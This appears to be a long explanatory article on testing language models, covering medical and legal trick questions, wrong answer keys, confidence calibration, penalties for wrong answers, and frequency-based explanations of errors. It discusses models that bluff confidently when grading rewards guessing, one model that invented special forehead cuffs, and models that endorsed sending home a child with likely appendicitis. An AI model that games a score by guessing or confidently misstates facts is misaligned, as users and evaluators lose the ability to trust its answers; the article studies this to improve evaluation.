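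Nananukul and Kejriwal also looked for memorised questions by giving the models only the options and asking them to reconstruct the question. The strongest models did this for about one question in four. Their accuracy held up on the questions they could not reconstruct, which is evidence that high scores do not come mainly from memorised questions. The check is indirect, though, because a model might guess a question from four distinctive options.

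A new exam avoids most of this difficulty. *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models on 4 Spanish Health Professions Specialty-Access Examinations* used the January 2026 entrance exams for specialists in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy. Results from real candidates are also available for such exams, so researchers can compare how hard each question is for people and for models.

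### Familiar symptoms in unusual patients

The question about the patient without a brain comes from mARC-QA, a set of 100 questions by Kim and colleagues. Each contains a familiar cue that suggests a routine response, along with a detail that makes that response wrong. Giving the routine response anyway is an example of what psychologists call the *Einstellung* effect, in which a habitual method keeps a person from seeing a better one. The questions need only basic clinical knowledge, and 53% include the option of seeking more information.

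Kim and colleagues ran every model 15 times, changing the patient's age by a few days between runs. Five physicians answered the same questions within two hours and averaged 66%. The best models were DeepSeek-R1 at 52%, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro at 50%, and o1 at 48%. Three models trained for medicine scored close to zero because their answers went off topic. Scores so far below chance suggest that these models failed to answer in the required form, and they give little evidence about the models' medical knowledge.

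In one question, a blood pressure reading is unreliable because of the patient's amputated limbs. o1 recommended measuring again on the forehead and falsely claimed that special cuffs exist for this purpose. The model may have already held this false belief, or it may have invented the cuffs to justify the routine of repeating a doubtful reading. A tester could check by asking in a new conversation where on the body a cuff can measure blood pressure.

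Some newer models have since caught up with the physicians. *Advances in LLM Reasoning Enable Flexibility in Clinical Problem-Solving* (Shidara, Prem and colleagues, 2026), by many of the same researchers, repeated the test in January 2026. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 75% with reasoning set to its highest level. Its score and those of Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 Fast did not differ significantly from the physicians' scores, while models without reasoning still did poorly.

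These results do not establish that Claude is better than physicians. Claude's published 95% interval, 74% to 76%, is far too narrow for a test of 100 questions. Allowing for the choice of questions would widen it to about 66% to 82%. This overlaps the physicians' interval of 55% to 75%, which is based on only five people. Kim and colleagues have put the questions online, so anyone who tests a later model should first check whether it has memorised them.

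### Having specialists classify the errors

Sorting specialist errors by cause usually takes someone who knows the subject. *MedEinst* (2026) offers a useful classification for diagnosis. Its authors examined the written reasoning of GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B on cases where one piece of evidence should change the diagnosis. They sorted the errors into three kinds:

- Blindness: the model never mentions the decisive evidence.
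- Underthinking: it mentions the evidence but settles on the most likely diagnosis without testing it.
- Overthinking: it invents a mechanism to make the evidence fit the wrong diagnosis. The authors associate this with more advanced models such as GPT-5.

The forehead cuff example looks like overthinking, but one from Handler and colleagues is closer to underthinking. The prompt describes a five-year-old with clear signs of appendicitis, then asks for notes to send the child home with antibiotics. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused, but Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 endorsed the plan, sometimes while naming appendicitis as the leading diagnosis. Those two models identified the danger but did not use that information to question the request.

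These categories cover only knowledge that a model fails to apply. A tester also needs labels for errors caused by a missing fact, a false fact or a faulty question. Two specialists should label each error independently, without knowing which model made it. If they often disagree about the cause, the tester should report only whether knowledge was missing or misapplied.

### Legal questions

Legal answers need at least three checks, which a scorer should record separately. A cited case has to exist, support the claim, and apply in the relevant place at the relevant time. A search easily exposes an invented case, but a real case that does not support the claim can mislead someone who checks only that the case exists.

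Researchers first studied legal hallucinations, which are invented or false statements about the law, in general language models. Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) profiled these errors in *Large Legal Fictions* and published the data for later tests.

Questions with false premises are easy to write in law because testers can check the facts in court records. For example, a tester might ask why Justice Thurgood Marshall dissented in *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 case on racial segregation in schools. Marshall was not yet a judge, and the decision was unanimous. Asking how the justices voted would show whether the model can state that the decision was unanimous. "Why did Justice Harlan dissent in *Plessy v. Ferguson*?" is a good control because it has the same form but a true premise.

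Legal publishers tried to reduce these errors with retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches a database and gives the model the documents it finds. Some advertised the results as free of hallucinations. Magesh and Surani (2024) tested this claim in *Hallucination-Free?*, a preregistered study, meaning they fixed their plan in advance. Lexis+ AI, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, less often than GPT-4 used as a general chatbot. These rates are for products from 2024 and are a poor guide to current ones.

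When a model answers using a database search, the tester has to save the retrieved documents as well as the answer. If the right case is missing from the documents, the search failed. If the case was retrieved but the answer contradicts it, the model misapplied it. Asking the model for the fact without the database does not distinguish these two failures.

### Wrong answer keys and changing rules

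Errors in the answer key matter most when models score close to the maximum. MedQA's test set has 1,273 questions, so a model with 98% accuracy is marked wrong on about 25 of them. If 1% of the answers in the key were wrong, those 13 or so questions could account for about half of the model's apparent errors.

Nananukul and Kejriwal describe an easy way to find questions that may be flawed. They took those that all 12 models in their main comparison got wrong, then flagged any on which at least eight models chose the same wrong answer. Agreement among models can also come from a shared misconception, so specialists should answer the flagged questions without seeing the answer key. The method will miss an error in the key if the models have memorised the same wrong answer from a public exam, because their answers will match the key.

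Kim and colleagues had to consider whether their answer key was wrong on the 20 of 100 questions that most of the physicians missed. DeepSeek-R1 was consistently right on 45% of those questions and consistently wrong on 40%. Kim and colleagues argue that flawed questions would have produced inconsistent answers. This is unconvincing, because a model that gives the correct answer every time will be consistently marked wrong if the key is faulty. They found no systematic flaws in the eight questions that both DeepSeek-R1 and most physicians missed, but physicians who had not written the questions should have checked them.

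Part of the brainstem usually remains in real cases of anencephaly, so a neurologist might object that some bleeding is possible even in the example of the patient without a brain. Stating that the patient has no brain tissue at all would remove this objection.

A correct answer key can also become outdated or apply in only one country. For example, the US Preventive Services Task Force lowered its recommended age for starting bowel cancer screening in people at average risk from 50 to 45 in 2021, while England's national programme starts at 50. A model that answers "50" could therefore be right for England, be relying on outdated US guidance, or have ignored the country in the question.

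The prompt should state the country and the date, and the answer key should record the rule's source and when someone last checked it. The tester can then ask the same question for the United States and for England. A model that answers 45 for the United States and 50 for England has applied the location correctly. If it gives the same answer for both, asking for each country's rule separately will show whether it can state both correctly.

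### Exam questions and real work

Medical exams are a weak substitute for clinical work, even when their answer keys are correct. An exam supplies the relevant facts and usually a list of possible answers, whereas a patient may leave out the most important symptom.

A model can sometimes answer a question correctly without the information the question is meant to require. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu et al., 2025) found that leading models often answered medical questions about images correctly even after the researchers removed the images. Anyone using such a test should also run it without the images. If the score barely changes, the test does not measure how well the model reads images.

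Top models score about 92 on medical exams, but the best score on BRIDGE, a test of practical tasks built from health records, case reports and consultations, was 44.8%, according to Medical Economics' *Medical AI scores high on exams but stumbles on real patient care* (2026). The tasks differ in many ways, so the gap cannot be attributed to weaker reasoning alone. A fairer comparison would base both the exam questions and the practical tasks on the same patients.

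Handler and colleagues tested models in conditions closer to ordinary use, with 861 questions from HealthBench, a set of health conversations with scoring criteria written by physicians. When a question left out important information but contained no obvious danger signs, the models answered without asking for clarification in 73% to 96% of cases. When a question left out important information and contained signs of an emergency, they failed to recommend urgent care in 5% to 36% of cases.

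The first of these rates may exaggerate the problem. When one patient asked about recurrent hand tremors, Grok 3 listed possible causes, gave interim advice and recommended follow-up care. Its reply scored 0.08 on the physicians' criteria, compared with 0.75 for a shorter reply that put seeing a healthcare provider first. Many patients might reasonably want the list as well. GPT-5.4 also judged the main results, in which it had the lowest overall failure rate on these questions, 21%. Before relying on that ranking, a tester should have a sample of the replies labeled by clinicians who don't know which model wrote each one.

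## Measuring how confident the wrong answers are

Exam scores count a wrong answer the same whether the model stated it flatly or said it was guessing. A confident error does more harm, because the reader has less reason to check it. A tester can measure confidence by asking the model for a percentage, reading the probability the model gave to its answer, or repeating the question and counting how often the answer stays the same.

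### Where the number comes from

Any model can state its confidence as a percentage. In *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a set of very difficult questions from many academic fields, models must give an answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%. A model writes this number the same way it writes the rest of its text, so the number may reflect habit more than the chance of being right. On questions that *ConfidenceBench* (2026) classes as unknowable, models tended to state 25%, the test's value for "I don't know", although they were right far more often than that.

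The probability a model gives an answer is easiest to use with multiple-choice questions, where the tester compares the probabilities of A, B, C and D. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reproduces OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on such questions. The probabilities closely matched how often the answers were right after pretraining, but matched less closely after reinforcement learning.

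Probabilities are harder to interpret for written answers. A long answer can have a low probability even if every token in it is likely, and the model may divide the remaining probability among other wordings of the same fact. In reasoning mode, the reasoning steps may already contain the answer, which makes the final tokens almost certain even if the reasoning was doubtful. These probabilities are also unavailable for many commercial models.

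Asking a model the same question several times can reveal that it is guessing. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong, though each would have looked confident on its own.

Agreement between runs is weaker evidence, because a model can make the same mistake every time. In Opper's test, 33 models recommended walking to the car wash in all ten repeats. The tester also has to group answers that mean the same thing and avoid a temperature of 0, at which even a guess will usually repeat.

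For a commercial model, it makes sense to collect both a stated confidence percentage and repeated answers to the same question. If ten runs all include a stated confidence of 95% but give four different dates, the percentage is unreliable.

### Calculating calibration error

A model is well calibrated if it is right about 70% of the time when it states 70% confidence, and likewise for other values. To check this, the tester groups answers with similar confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The root mean square (RMS) calibration error combines the gaps:

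RMS calibration error = √( Σₖ (nₖ / N) × (accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ)² )

Here nₖ is the number of answers in group k, and N is the total number of answers. An error of 0 means that confidence and accuracy match in every group. The following results are invented:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 13 | 65% | 15 too low |
| 75% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 5 too high |
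| 95% | 50 | 35 | 70% | 25 too high |

The calibration error is √(0.2 × 15² + 0.3 × 5² + 0.5 × 25²), or about 19 points. The gap between the model's average confidence (80%) and its overall accuracy (69%) is only 11 points, because the underconfidence in the top row cancels some of the overconfidence in the bottom row.

The bottom row shows the confident errors. At 95% confidence, 50 answers should include two or three mistakes, but these include 15, almost half of the model's 31 wrong answers. A tester should report this count along with the calibration error.

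Calibration error can be low even when the stated confidence does not help tell right answers from wrong ones. For example, if the model stated 69%, its overall accuracy, for every answer, its calibration error would be 0. The Brier score reflects both calibration and how well the confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. For a wrong answer, (p − y)² is 0.90 at 95% confidence and 0.25 at 50%.

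In *ConfidenceBench*, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the highest accuracy, 82.7%, but Claude Opus 4.6 had the best (lowest) Brier score among the models, 0.103. One human tester scored 0.105 with an accuracy of only 70.5%. Five of the 15 models did worse than 0.1875, the score for stating 25% confidence every time and being right 25% of the time.

Small groups inflate the calibration error. In a group of 20 answers at 50% confidence, even a perfectly calibrated model would typically be off by about 11 percentage points by chance. *AssertBench* (2025) sorts the answers by confidence and puts 50 in each group, while *TCSAlgBench* (2026) uses a setting of 40. Results are comparable only if the tester groups every model's answers the same way.

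### Calibration on Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI created Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 questions. The accuracy and calibration figures below come from Scale AI's results of 1 May 2026, as reproduced in Wikipedia's *Humanity's Last Exam*. The last column, calculated for comparison, gives the approximate calibration error of a model with the same accuracy that stated 95% confidence on every question.

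| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if always 95% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51 | 49 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38 | 51 |
| Muse Spark | 40.6% | 50 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47 | 59 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67 | 71 |

GPT-5.4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 did clearly better than a model that always gives 95% confidence. Gemini did slightly worse than such a model, so it probably gave very high confidence on nearly every question, whether its answer was right or wrong.

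The last column also shows why calibration errors from different years are hard to compare. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* reports that models had calibration errors above 80% and accuracy below 10% when the exam first appeared. A model that always states 95% confidence would cut its error from 85 to 50 points just by raising its accuracy from 10% to 45%. Part of the drop in calibration error since early 2025 may therefore come from more right answers, without any better awareness of the wrong ones.

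The exam probably makes models look more overconfident than they are on ordinary questions. Contributors could submit a question only if several leading models failed it, which favours questions that mislead models. Errors in the answer key also make models look more overconfident, because some confident right answers are marked wrong. According to *Humanity's Last Exam*, the research organisation FutureHouse suggested in 2025 that about 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong, and the exam's creators partly replicated this finding.

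Calibration results for newer models are scarce. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, has run some of them on the exam, including Claude Fable 5, but scores them only on accuracy.

### Penalising wrong answers

A tester can also measure overconfidence without asking for a percentage, by letting the model abstain and taking off points for errors. Kalai and colleagues propose 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. The prompt states the threshold t and the penalty. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is:

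p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is above 0 only when p, the chance that the answer is right, is greater than the threshold t. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 at t = 0.5, 3 at t = 0.75 and 9 at t = 0.9. (The paper gives 2 for t = 0.75, but its formula gives 3.) With a penalty of 3, an answer with a 60% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should abstain. With an 80% chance, the expected score is +0.2.

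The tester then runs the same questions at several thresholds. As t rises, the model should abstain more often, and the share of its remaining answers that are right should stay above t. If only 70% of those answers are right at t = 0.9, the model is overconfident.

### Does ordinary grading reward guessing?

Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, argue that this teaches models to guess. A guess at a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while "I don't know" always earns 0. A model that always guesses when unsure will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that answers "I don't know".

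Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, including IFEval and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine used right/wrong grading and gave no credit for abstaining. Developers want high scores on these tests, so they have a reason to train models that guess. The researchers conclude that adding more hallucination tests won't be enough, and that the main benchmarks should state a penalty for errors.

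The arithmetic is sound, but the claim about training is less certain. The paper supports it with the benchmark survey and a comparison with students taking exams, but does not compare models trained under the two kinds of grading. *AbstentionBench* reports that Tülu 3 abstained less after training on program-checked answers, which fits the claim but comes from a single model.

One objection is that any threshold is arbitrary, since a wrong drug dose does more harm than a wrong film title. Kalai and colleagues reply that the exact value matters less if the prompt states it, because a good model can then adjust. Another objection is that sorting answers into right, wrong and "I don't know" ignores hedged or partly correct ones. They accept this, but point out that ordinary grading ignores such answers too. Giving models a search engine doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because guessing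 still raises the expected score whenever the search finds nothing useful.

Penalties also can't prevent errors that a model makes with high confidence. If it gives "walk" a 95% chance of being the right answer to the car-wash question, it will recommend walking even at t = 0.9. Better grading may therefore reduce guesses about obscure facts more than wrong answers to trick questions.

The paper has a separate explanation for why errors arise. A model that can't reliably tell valid answers from invalid ones will also generate invalid ones, especially about facts that follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining. A finished product could still avoid errors by answering only the questions it has in a database and otherwise abstaining.

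*Innovation* (2026) notes that an earlier version of this theory had no real notion of truth, because it counted any statement that could occur in the source of the training documents as a fact. The 2025 paper adds prompts and "I don't know" answers, and it separates valid answers from errors. It still assumes that the training data are free of errors, but Kalai and colleagues argue that realistic data would only raise the error rate.

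### How the choice of score changes the ranking

Artificial Analysis applies a penalty of this kind in a test of specialist knowledge. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe 6,000 questions on business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. One asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The answer is 24.8, so "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and "I'm not certain" counts as an abstention. With c correct, p partially correct and i incorrect answers, and a abstentions, the main scores are:

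accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The net score was originally called the Omniscience Index. It subtracts a point for each error, which corresponds to t = 0.5.

The hallucination rate is easy to misread because it leaves out correct answers. In 2025, GPT-5 had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%. This means it gave wrong answers to 81% of the remaining 61% of questions, or about 49% of all questions.

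Two hypothetical models show how much the choice of score matters. On 100 questions, Model A answers 50 correctly and 40 incorrectly, and abstains on 10. Model B answers 40 correctly and 10 incorrectly, and abstains on 50.

| Score | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50% | 40% | A |
| Accuracy when it answers | 56% | 80% | B |
| Hallucination rate | 80% | 17% | B |
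| Total points, t = 0.2 (penalty 0.25) | 40 | 37.5 | A |
| Total points, t = 0.5 (penalty 1) | 10 | 30 | B |
| Total points, t = 0.75 (penalty 3) | −70 | 10 | B |

Model A gives 10 more right answers and 30 more wrong ones than Model B, so it ranks first only if the penalty for an error is less than a third of a point, which corresponds to a threshold below 0.25. These totals come from scoring the same answers with different penalties. If the prompt stated each penalty, the models might abstain more or less often.

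The ranking of real models also depends on the scoring rule. On 1 November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranked Claude Fable 5.1 first on accuracy, at 68%, but third on net score, at 46. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, with a hallucination rate of 11%. Claude Opus 5.5 came second with 48, too close to Fable 5.1 for a firm ranking. These figures imply that Fable 5.1 answered about 22% of questions wrongly, while Gemini 4 Carbon answered about 59% correctly and 5% wrongly. Fable 5.1 would therefore rank above Gemini 4 Carbon only at thresholds below about 0.35.

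The best net score on the original version rose from 4.8 for Claude 4.1 Opus in November 2025 to 44 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, according to Artificial Analysis. In 2025, a model that abstained on every question would have scored 0 and ranked fourth of 36. Version 1.1 has 3,000 questions and leaves out some that had become too easy, so its scores cannot be compared with the earlier ones.

The hallucination rate should never be reported alone, because a model can lower it by refusing to answer. In September 2026 the model with the lowest rate, 1%, was MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that probably abstained on most questions. Artificial Analysis now includes both measures in its overall ranking of models, with up to 10 points for accuracy and up to 5 for a low hallucination rate. This partly does what Kalai and colleagues proposed. But a model that always abstains would still earn 5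 of those 15 points, the same as one that answers every question and gets half right.

Strict grading can also count a minor slip as a hallucination. Jackson and colleagues' published grading instructions mark "1.5" as incorrect when the answer is software version 1.5.0. Their prompt also tells the model that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, but does not state the penalty for a wrong answer. Users rarely include such a warning, so a tester who wants to know how often a model bluffs in ordinary use should also run the questions without it.

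## Explaining a failure by what the model was trained on

One common explanation for these failures is that a model favours answers, wordings and formats that were frequent in its training text, or that earned high ratings in later training, even when the prompt calls for something else. For example, a model may recommend walking to a nearby car wash, even though the car has to be there, because short distances usually go with walking in its training text. A low score or a confident wrong answer does not by itself show why a model failed.

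A tester could attribute almost any failure to the training data, because some common phrase or fact nearly always resembles the wrong answer. The explanation is useful only if testers can use it to predict which prompts will cause errors.

### What the explanation predicts

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, a common one (A) and an unusual one (B), and B is correct. By Bayes' rule:

P(A | prompt) / P(B | prompt) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(prompt | A) / P(prompt | B)]

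The first ratio on the right is how much more common A is than B in general. The second is how well the prompt fits A compared with B.

A secret message might end with "a bridge of their owl", where "own" would be the usual word. If the model decoding it has learned the code imperfectly, the coded letters may favour "owl" by only 20 to 1. If "own" is normally 1,000 times as likely as "owl" in that position, the model will favour "own" by 50 to 1. A model that had learned the code perfectly would rule out "own", however common it is.

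LLMs may not calculate anything like these ratios, but the formula leads to four predictions:

- When two tasks need the same steps, a model does better on the one that is more common in its training data.
- On a single task, it does better when the correct answer is likely text.
- Its wrong answers tend to be more common than the correct ones.
- These differences shrink as the model masters the task.

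If a model scored equally well on common and rare versions of a task, that would count against explaining its failures by its training data, provided that the two versions are equally hard and the model makes some mistakes on both. It would also count against this explanation if the model replaced common words with rare ones as often as it replaced rare words with common ones. If the rare version is also harder, a lower score on it is not evidence either way.

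The formula covers only how common an answer is. Later training can add other habits, such as guessing when the scoring rewards it.

### Ciphers, sorting and counting

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, made the first three predictions and tested them on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Their best-known experiment uses shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 13, known as rot-13, "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!".

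In one test, GPT-4 had to decode three sets of sentences from rot-13. The first came from a news site. In the second, some words were replaced with unlikely ones, and in the third, the words were also shuffled. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences correctly but only 13% of the shuffled ones, although the same letter-by-letter method works for both.

The errors also went in the predicted direction. When McCoy and colleagues changed one word in each ordinary sentence to a similar but implausible one, both models wrote the plausible version more often than the correct, implausible one. For example, "beige responsibility" became "big responsibility".

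One experiment tested whether common tasks are easier by having GPT-4 decode sentences in which each letter had been shifted a fixed number of places along the alphabet. It compared all 25 possible shifts. GPT-4 decoded 82% of sentences with a shift of one and 76% with a shift of three, but only 2% with a shift of two. The procedure for a shift of two is no harder, but that shift is much rarer in C4, a large public collection of web text. GPT-4's accuracy was at least 50% on the three most common shifts and below 3% on the other 22.

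McCoy and colleagues had models sort lists in alphabetical and reverse alphabetical order. Reverse order is rarer, but it might also be harder because it runs backwards. As a control, they also had the models sort numbers, since ascending and descending order are about equally common.

| Task | Mentions in C4 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words, alphabetical | 95,942 | 76% | 80% |
| Words, reverse alphabetical | 629 | 15% | 32% |
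| Numbers, ascending | 21,562 | 66% | 82% |
| Numbers, descending | 31,378 | 58% | 80% |

Reversing the order made little difference for numbers, so running backwards is probably not what made reverse alphabetical order hard.

A counting test controlled for difficulty even more closely. GPT-4 answered 30 when a list had 29 letters, and 30 is the more common number in text. To separate a number's frequency from its size, the test used numbers at least twice as frequent as their neighbours and compared accuracy on each with accuracy on the two numbers below it and the two above. These four neighbours have the same average size as the common number, but the models counted much more accurately when the common number was the answer.

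These experiments show that some tasks are harder for the models than others, but McCoy and colleagues don't claim that any are impossible. The prompts did not ask for step-by-step reasoning, which can raise accuracy considerably.

### Later models

The same researchers tested OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model, in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024). It decoded 92% of messages correctly when the answer was most likely and 47% when it was least likely. It was far more accurate than GPT-4, but the gap between its accuracy on likely and unlikely answers was no smaller.

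The gap between common and rare tasks almost disappeared, partly because o1-preview solved nearly all of both. When the researchers made sorting harder by using only words that start with "i", o1-preview again did better in alphabetical order than in reverse. It also wrote more reasoning for some rare tasks even when it got them right. For acronyms, it scored 100% when joining the first letters of words and 99.9% when joining the second letters, but used far more tokens on the second task. A tester whose model scores close to 100% on the common and rare versions of a task can make both harder or compare how long its reasoning is on each.

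*FreqBLiMP* (2026) tests whether openly available models favour a grammatical sentence over an ungrammatical one. On some sentence patterns, accuracy fell from 97.7% with common words to 87.7% with very rare ones. These figures leave out cases with no clear choice, which rose from 15.6% to 32.5%. If those count as failures, accuracy fell from about 82% to 59%. The researchers picked these patterns because performance declined on them, so the drop is not typical. Accuracy on a set of control patterns stayed near 98%.

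### Sentence structure as a misleading cue

A model may also learn to associate a certain sentence structure with a certain topic. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that answers "France" to both "Where is Paris located?" and "Quickly sit Paris clouded?". The second prompt is nonsense, but its words have the same parts of speech in the same order.

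To study this, they gave OLMo-2, a family of openly available models, extra training on 21,606 sentences that linked pairs of names, such as a place and its country. Each kind of fact had its own sentence structure. They then tested the models with:

- the original wording
- synonyms in the same structure
- words of opposite meaning in the same structure
- random words in the same structure
- a paraphrase with a different structure.

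With the usual structure for each kind of fact, the largest model gave the expected answer 94% of the time with the original wording and 93% of the time with words of opposite meaning. Random words reduced this to 13%, so structure alone was rarely enough. Putting a pair of names into the structure for a different kind of fact lowered the score for the original wording from 94% to 40%.

This shows that a model can learn to rely on structure, but the training gave it few other clues. Shaib and colleagues made every sentence deliberately vague. In one structure, the first name "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" the second. For Paris, the second name could be France or Europe, so the structure was the main clue to which fact the sentence called for, and a person who learned from the same sentences might use it too.

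They also looked for the effect in models without this extra training. When OLMo-2 7B judged the sentiment of tweets, it scored 85% with synonyms in a structure associated with that task and 48% with a structure from another task. Llama 4 Maverick scored 33% in both cases. This evidence is weaker because the researchers inferred the associations from the models' own scores instead of counting how often each structure occurred with each task in training. Inferring them this way may have created part of the gap.

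### Instructions that go against a habit

Instruction tuning teaches models habits such as formatting advice as a list and spelling correctly. *Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,012 prompts that require the opposite, half in English and half in Chinese. The table shows English results for OpenAI's o3 and two versions of Qwen3 235B.

| Type of prompt | Habit it goes against | o3 | Qwen3, reasoning | Qwen3, no reasoning |
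|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice question with no correct option | Choosing an option | 57% | 6% | 35% |
| Include a set number of typing errors | Correct spelling | 88% | 57% | 36% |
| Write code without comments | Explaining code | 83% | 80% | 85% |
| Give advice without lists or paragraph breaks | Structured formatting | 68% | 58% | 22% |
| Get some easy questions wrong on purpose | Correct answers | 79% | 58% | 22% |
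| Answer a simple question that looks like a classic problem | The usual solution | 71% | 40% | 47% |
| Follow the last of several changed instructions | Instructions that stay the same | 85% | 65% | 59% |
| Answer from a passage with a false claim | Stating the truth | 82% | 69% | 52% |

One prompt of the sixth type gives a car's weight as 1,500 kilograms, describes how the car accelerates, and ends with a question about its weight. Claude 4 Opus ignored the stated weight and calculated 91 kilograms.

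Results like this fit the explanation, but the scores as a whole are weak evidence for it. Zhang and colleagues inferred the habits from their experience with training data and did not measure how strong each one is in the tested models. All three models in the table did well at writing code without comments, even though this goes against an obvious habit.

Some of the prompts are also hard for other reasons. One asks for exactly one typing error in the first sentence, two in the second and three in the third, so the model has to count carefully as well as make deliberate errors. A fairer comparison would ask for one, two and three bold words in those sentences, which requires the same counting without the errors.

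Zhang and colleagues also gave five models 32 attempts at each prompt and kept the best. Four of the models scored close to 90% or higher, and the researchers take this as a sign that the tasks are within the models' ability. But a model with only a 7% chance of success per attempt would succeed at least once in 32 attempts about 90% of the time.

The translations are more informative because they keep the task nearly the same. When told to get some easy questions wrong, the reasoning version of Qwen3 succeeded 58% of the time in English and 95% in Chinese. Task difficulty can't easily explain this difference, so the cause is more likely the training in each language or the scoring.

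*Harness-IF* (2026) comes closer to measuring the habits themselves. It tests coding agents (models that edit code and run commands) and identifies rules that oppose the models' observed default behavior. All 12 models did worse on these rules than on the full set of rules. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 78.6% on them and 85.9% overall. An LLM judge was involved in 86.8% of the verdicts.

Some of this gap would appear even if a model's habits had no effect on how often it overlooks a rule. Suppose a model overlooks one rule in ten and follows the rest. It still passes when the overlooked rule matches what it does by default, so it would score 100% on rules that match its defaults and 90% on rules that go against them. The second kind of rule is therefore a better measure of whether a model follows instructions, but a lower score on those rules does not show that the model's habits made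 it disobey.

### A familiar association against a decisive detail

In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) developed TrapQA to test whether common associations can override a detail in the prompt. Their mathematical model, which is similar to the formula above, predicts that the more frequent association wins, but it assumes that the prompt does not change the relative plausibility of the two candidates. In a real question, the decisive detail should change that plausibility. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that strong evidence in the prompt can reverse the result, so their experiments matter more than the proof.

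The larger part of TrapQA has 2,925 questions about scientists. Each question gives two names and a description that fits both people, then adds a fact that rules one of them out. The researchers also asked about the relevant facts separately, with one question for each scientist. In another version, they put both scientists' profiles in the prompt.

| Model | Reasoning | Wrong, names only | Wrong, both facts known | Wrong, profiles given |
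|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | off | 37.2% | 34.5% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | on | 10.6% | 6.0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | low | 23.9% | 19.0% | 0.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | high | 6.2% | 2.6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | low | 11.8% | 7.9% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | high | 10.3% | 6.2% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | low | 2.5% | 2.0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | high | 3.1% | 2.6% | 0% |

The fourth column covers only cases where the model answered both separate questions correctly. Errors in these cases are good evidence that models can fail to apply facts they can state, although some of the correct answers may have been lucky guesses. Gemini helped write the questions, which may have given it an advantage.

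The role of frequency is less clear. Hu and colleagues measured each scientist's fame by the traffic, length and links of their Wikipedia page. In every setting, every model made fewer mistakes when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, which is the opposite of what we would expect if models simply favoured famous names. Claude Sonnet 4.6 on low reasoning was wrong 17.4% of the time when the wrong scientist was more famous and 34.2% of the time otherwise.

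They conclude that the errors come from specific associations, such as one between a scientist and an award. This is possible, but they did not measure those associations. Fame may also have two opposite effects. A model that sees a name more often may be more likely to give it as an answer, but it also learns more about that person, including the fact that rules them out. The tester could repeat the comparison using only questions where the model knew both facts. If the more famous scientist still attracted fewer errors, that would be stronger evidence against a simple preference for famous names.

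The other part of TrapQA has 500 everyday questions similar to the car-wash question. Error rates ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek without reasoning. Hu and colleagues note that they could not see the models' training data, so they cannot show that frequency caused any particular error.

### Testing frequency separately from difficulty

A tester can adapt McCoy's counting experiment to test how well a model follows instructions. The tester asks for a list of exactly 50 English verbs, separated by commas and without numbering, and uses separate prompts to ask for 49 and 51. Writing 51 verbs is only slightly harder than writing 50, but people ask for 50 of something far more often.

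If length is the only difficulty, accuracy should fall slightly from 49 to 50 to 51 verbs. If frequency matters, accuracy should be highest at 50, and many of the wrong answers to the other two prompts should contain exactly 50 verbs. The tester should record these predictions before running the prompts, then try other round numbers, since a single set could give this result by chance.

The tester also has to check which version of a question is more common in the training data, rather than guess. Kalai and colleagues suggest that models may get "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?" wrong because the question is rare in training data. But it is a version of a well-known puzzle, so it could also be common. Another possible explanation is that lead appears near the word "heavy" more often than feathers do.

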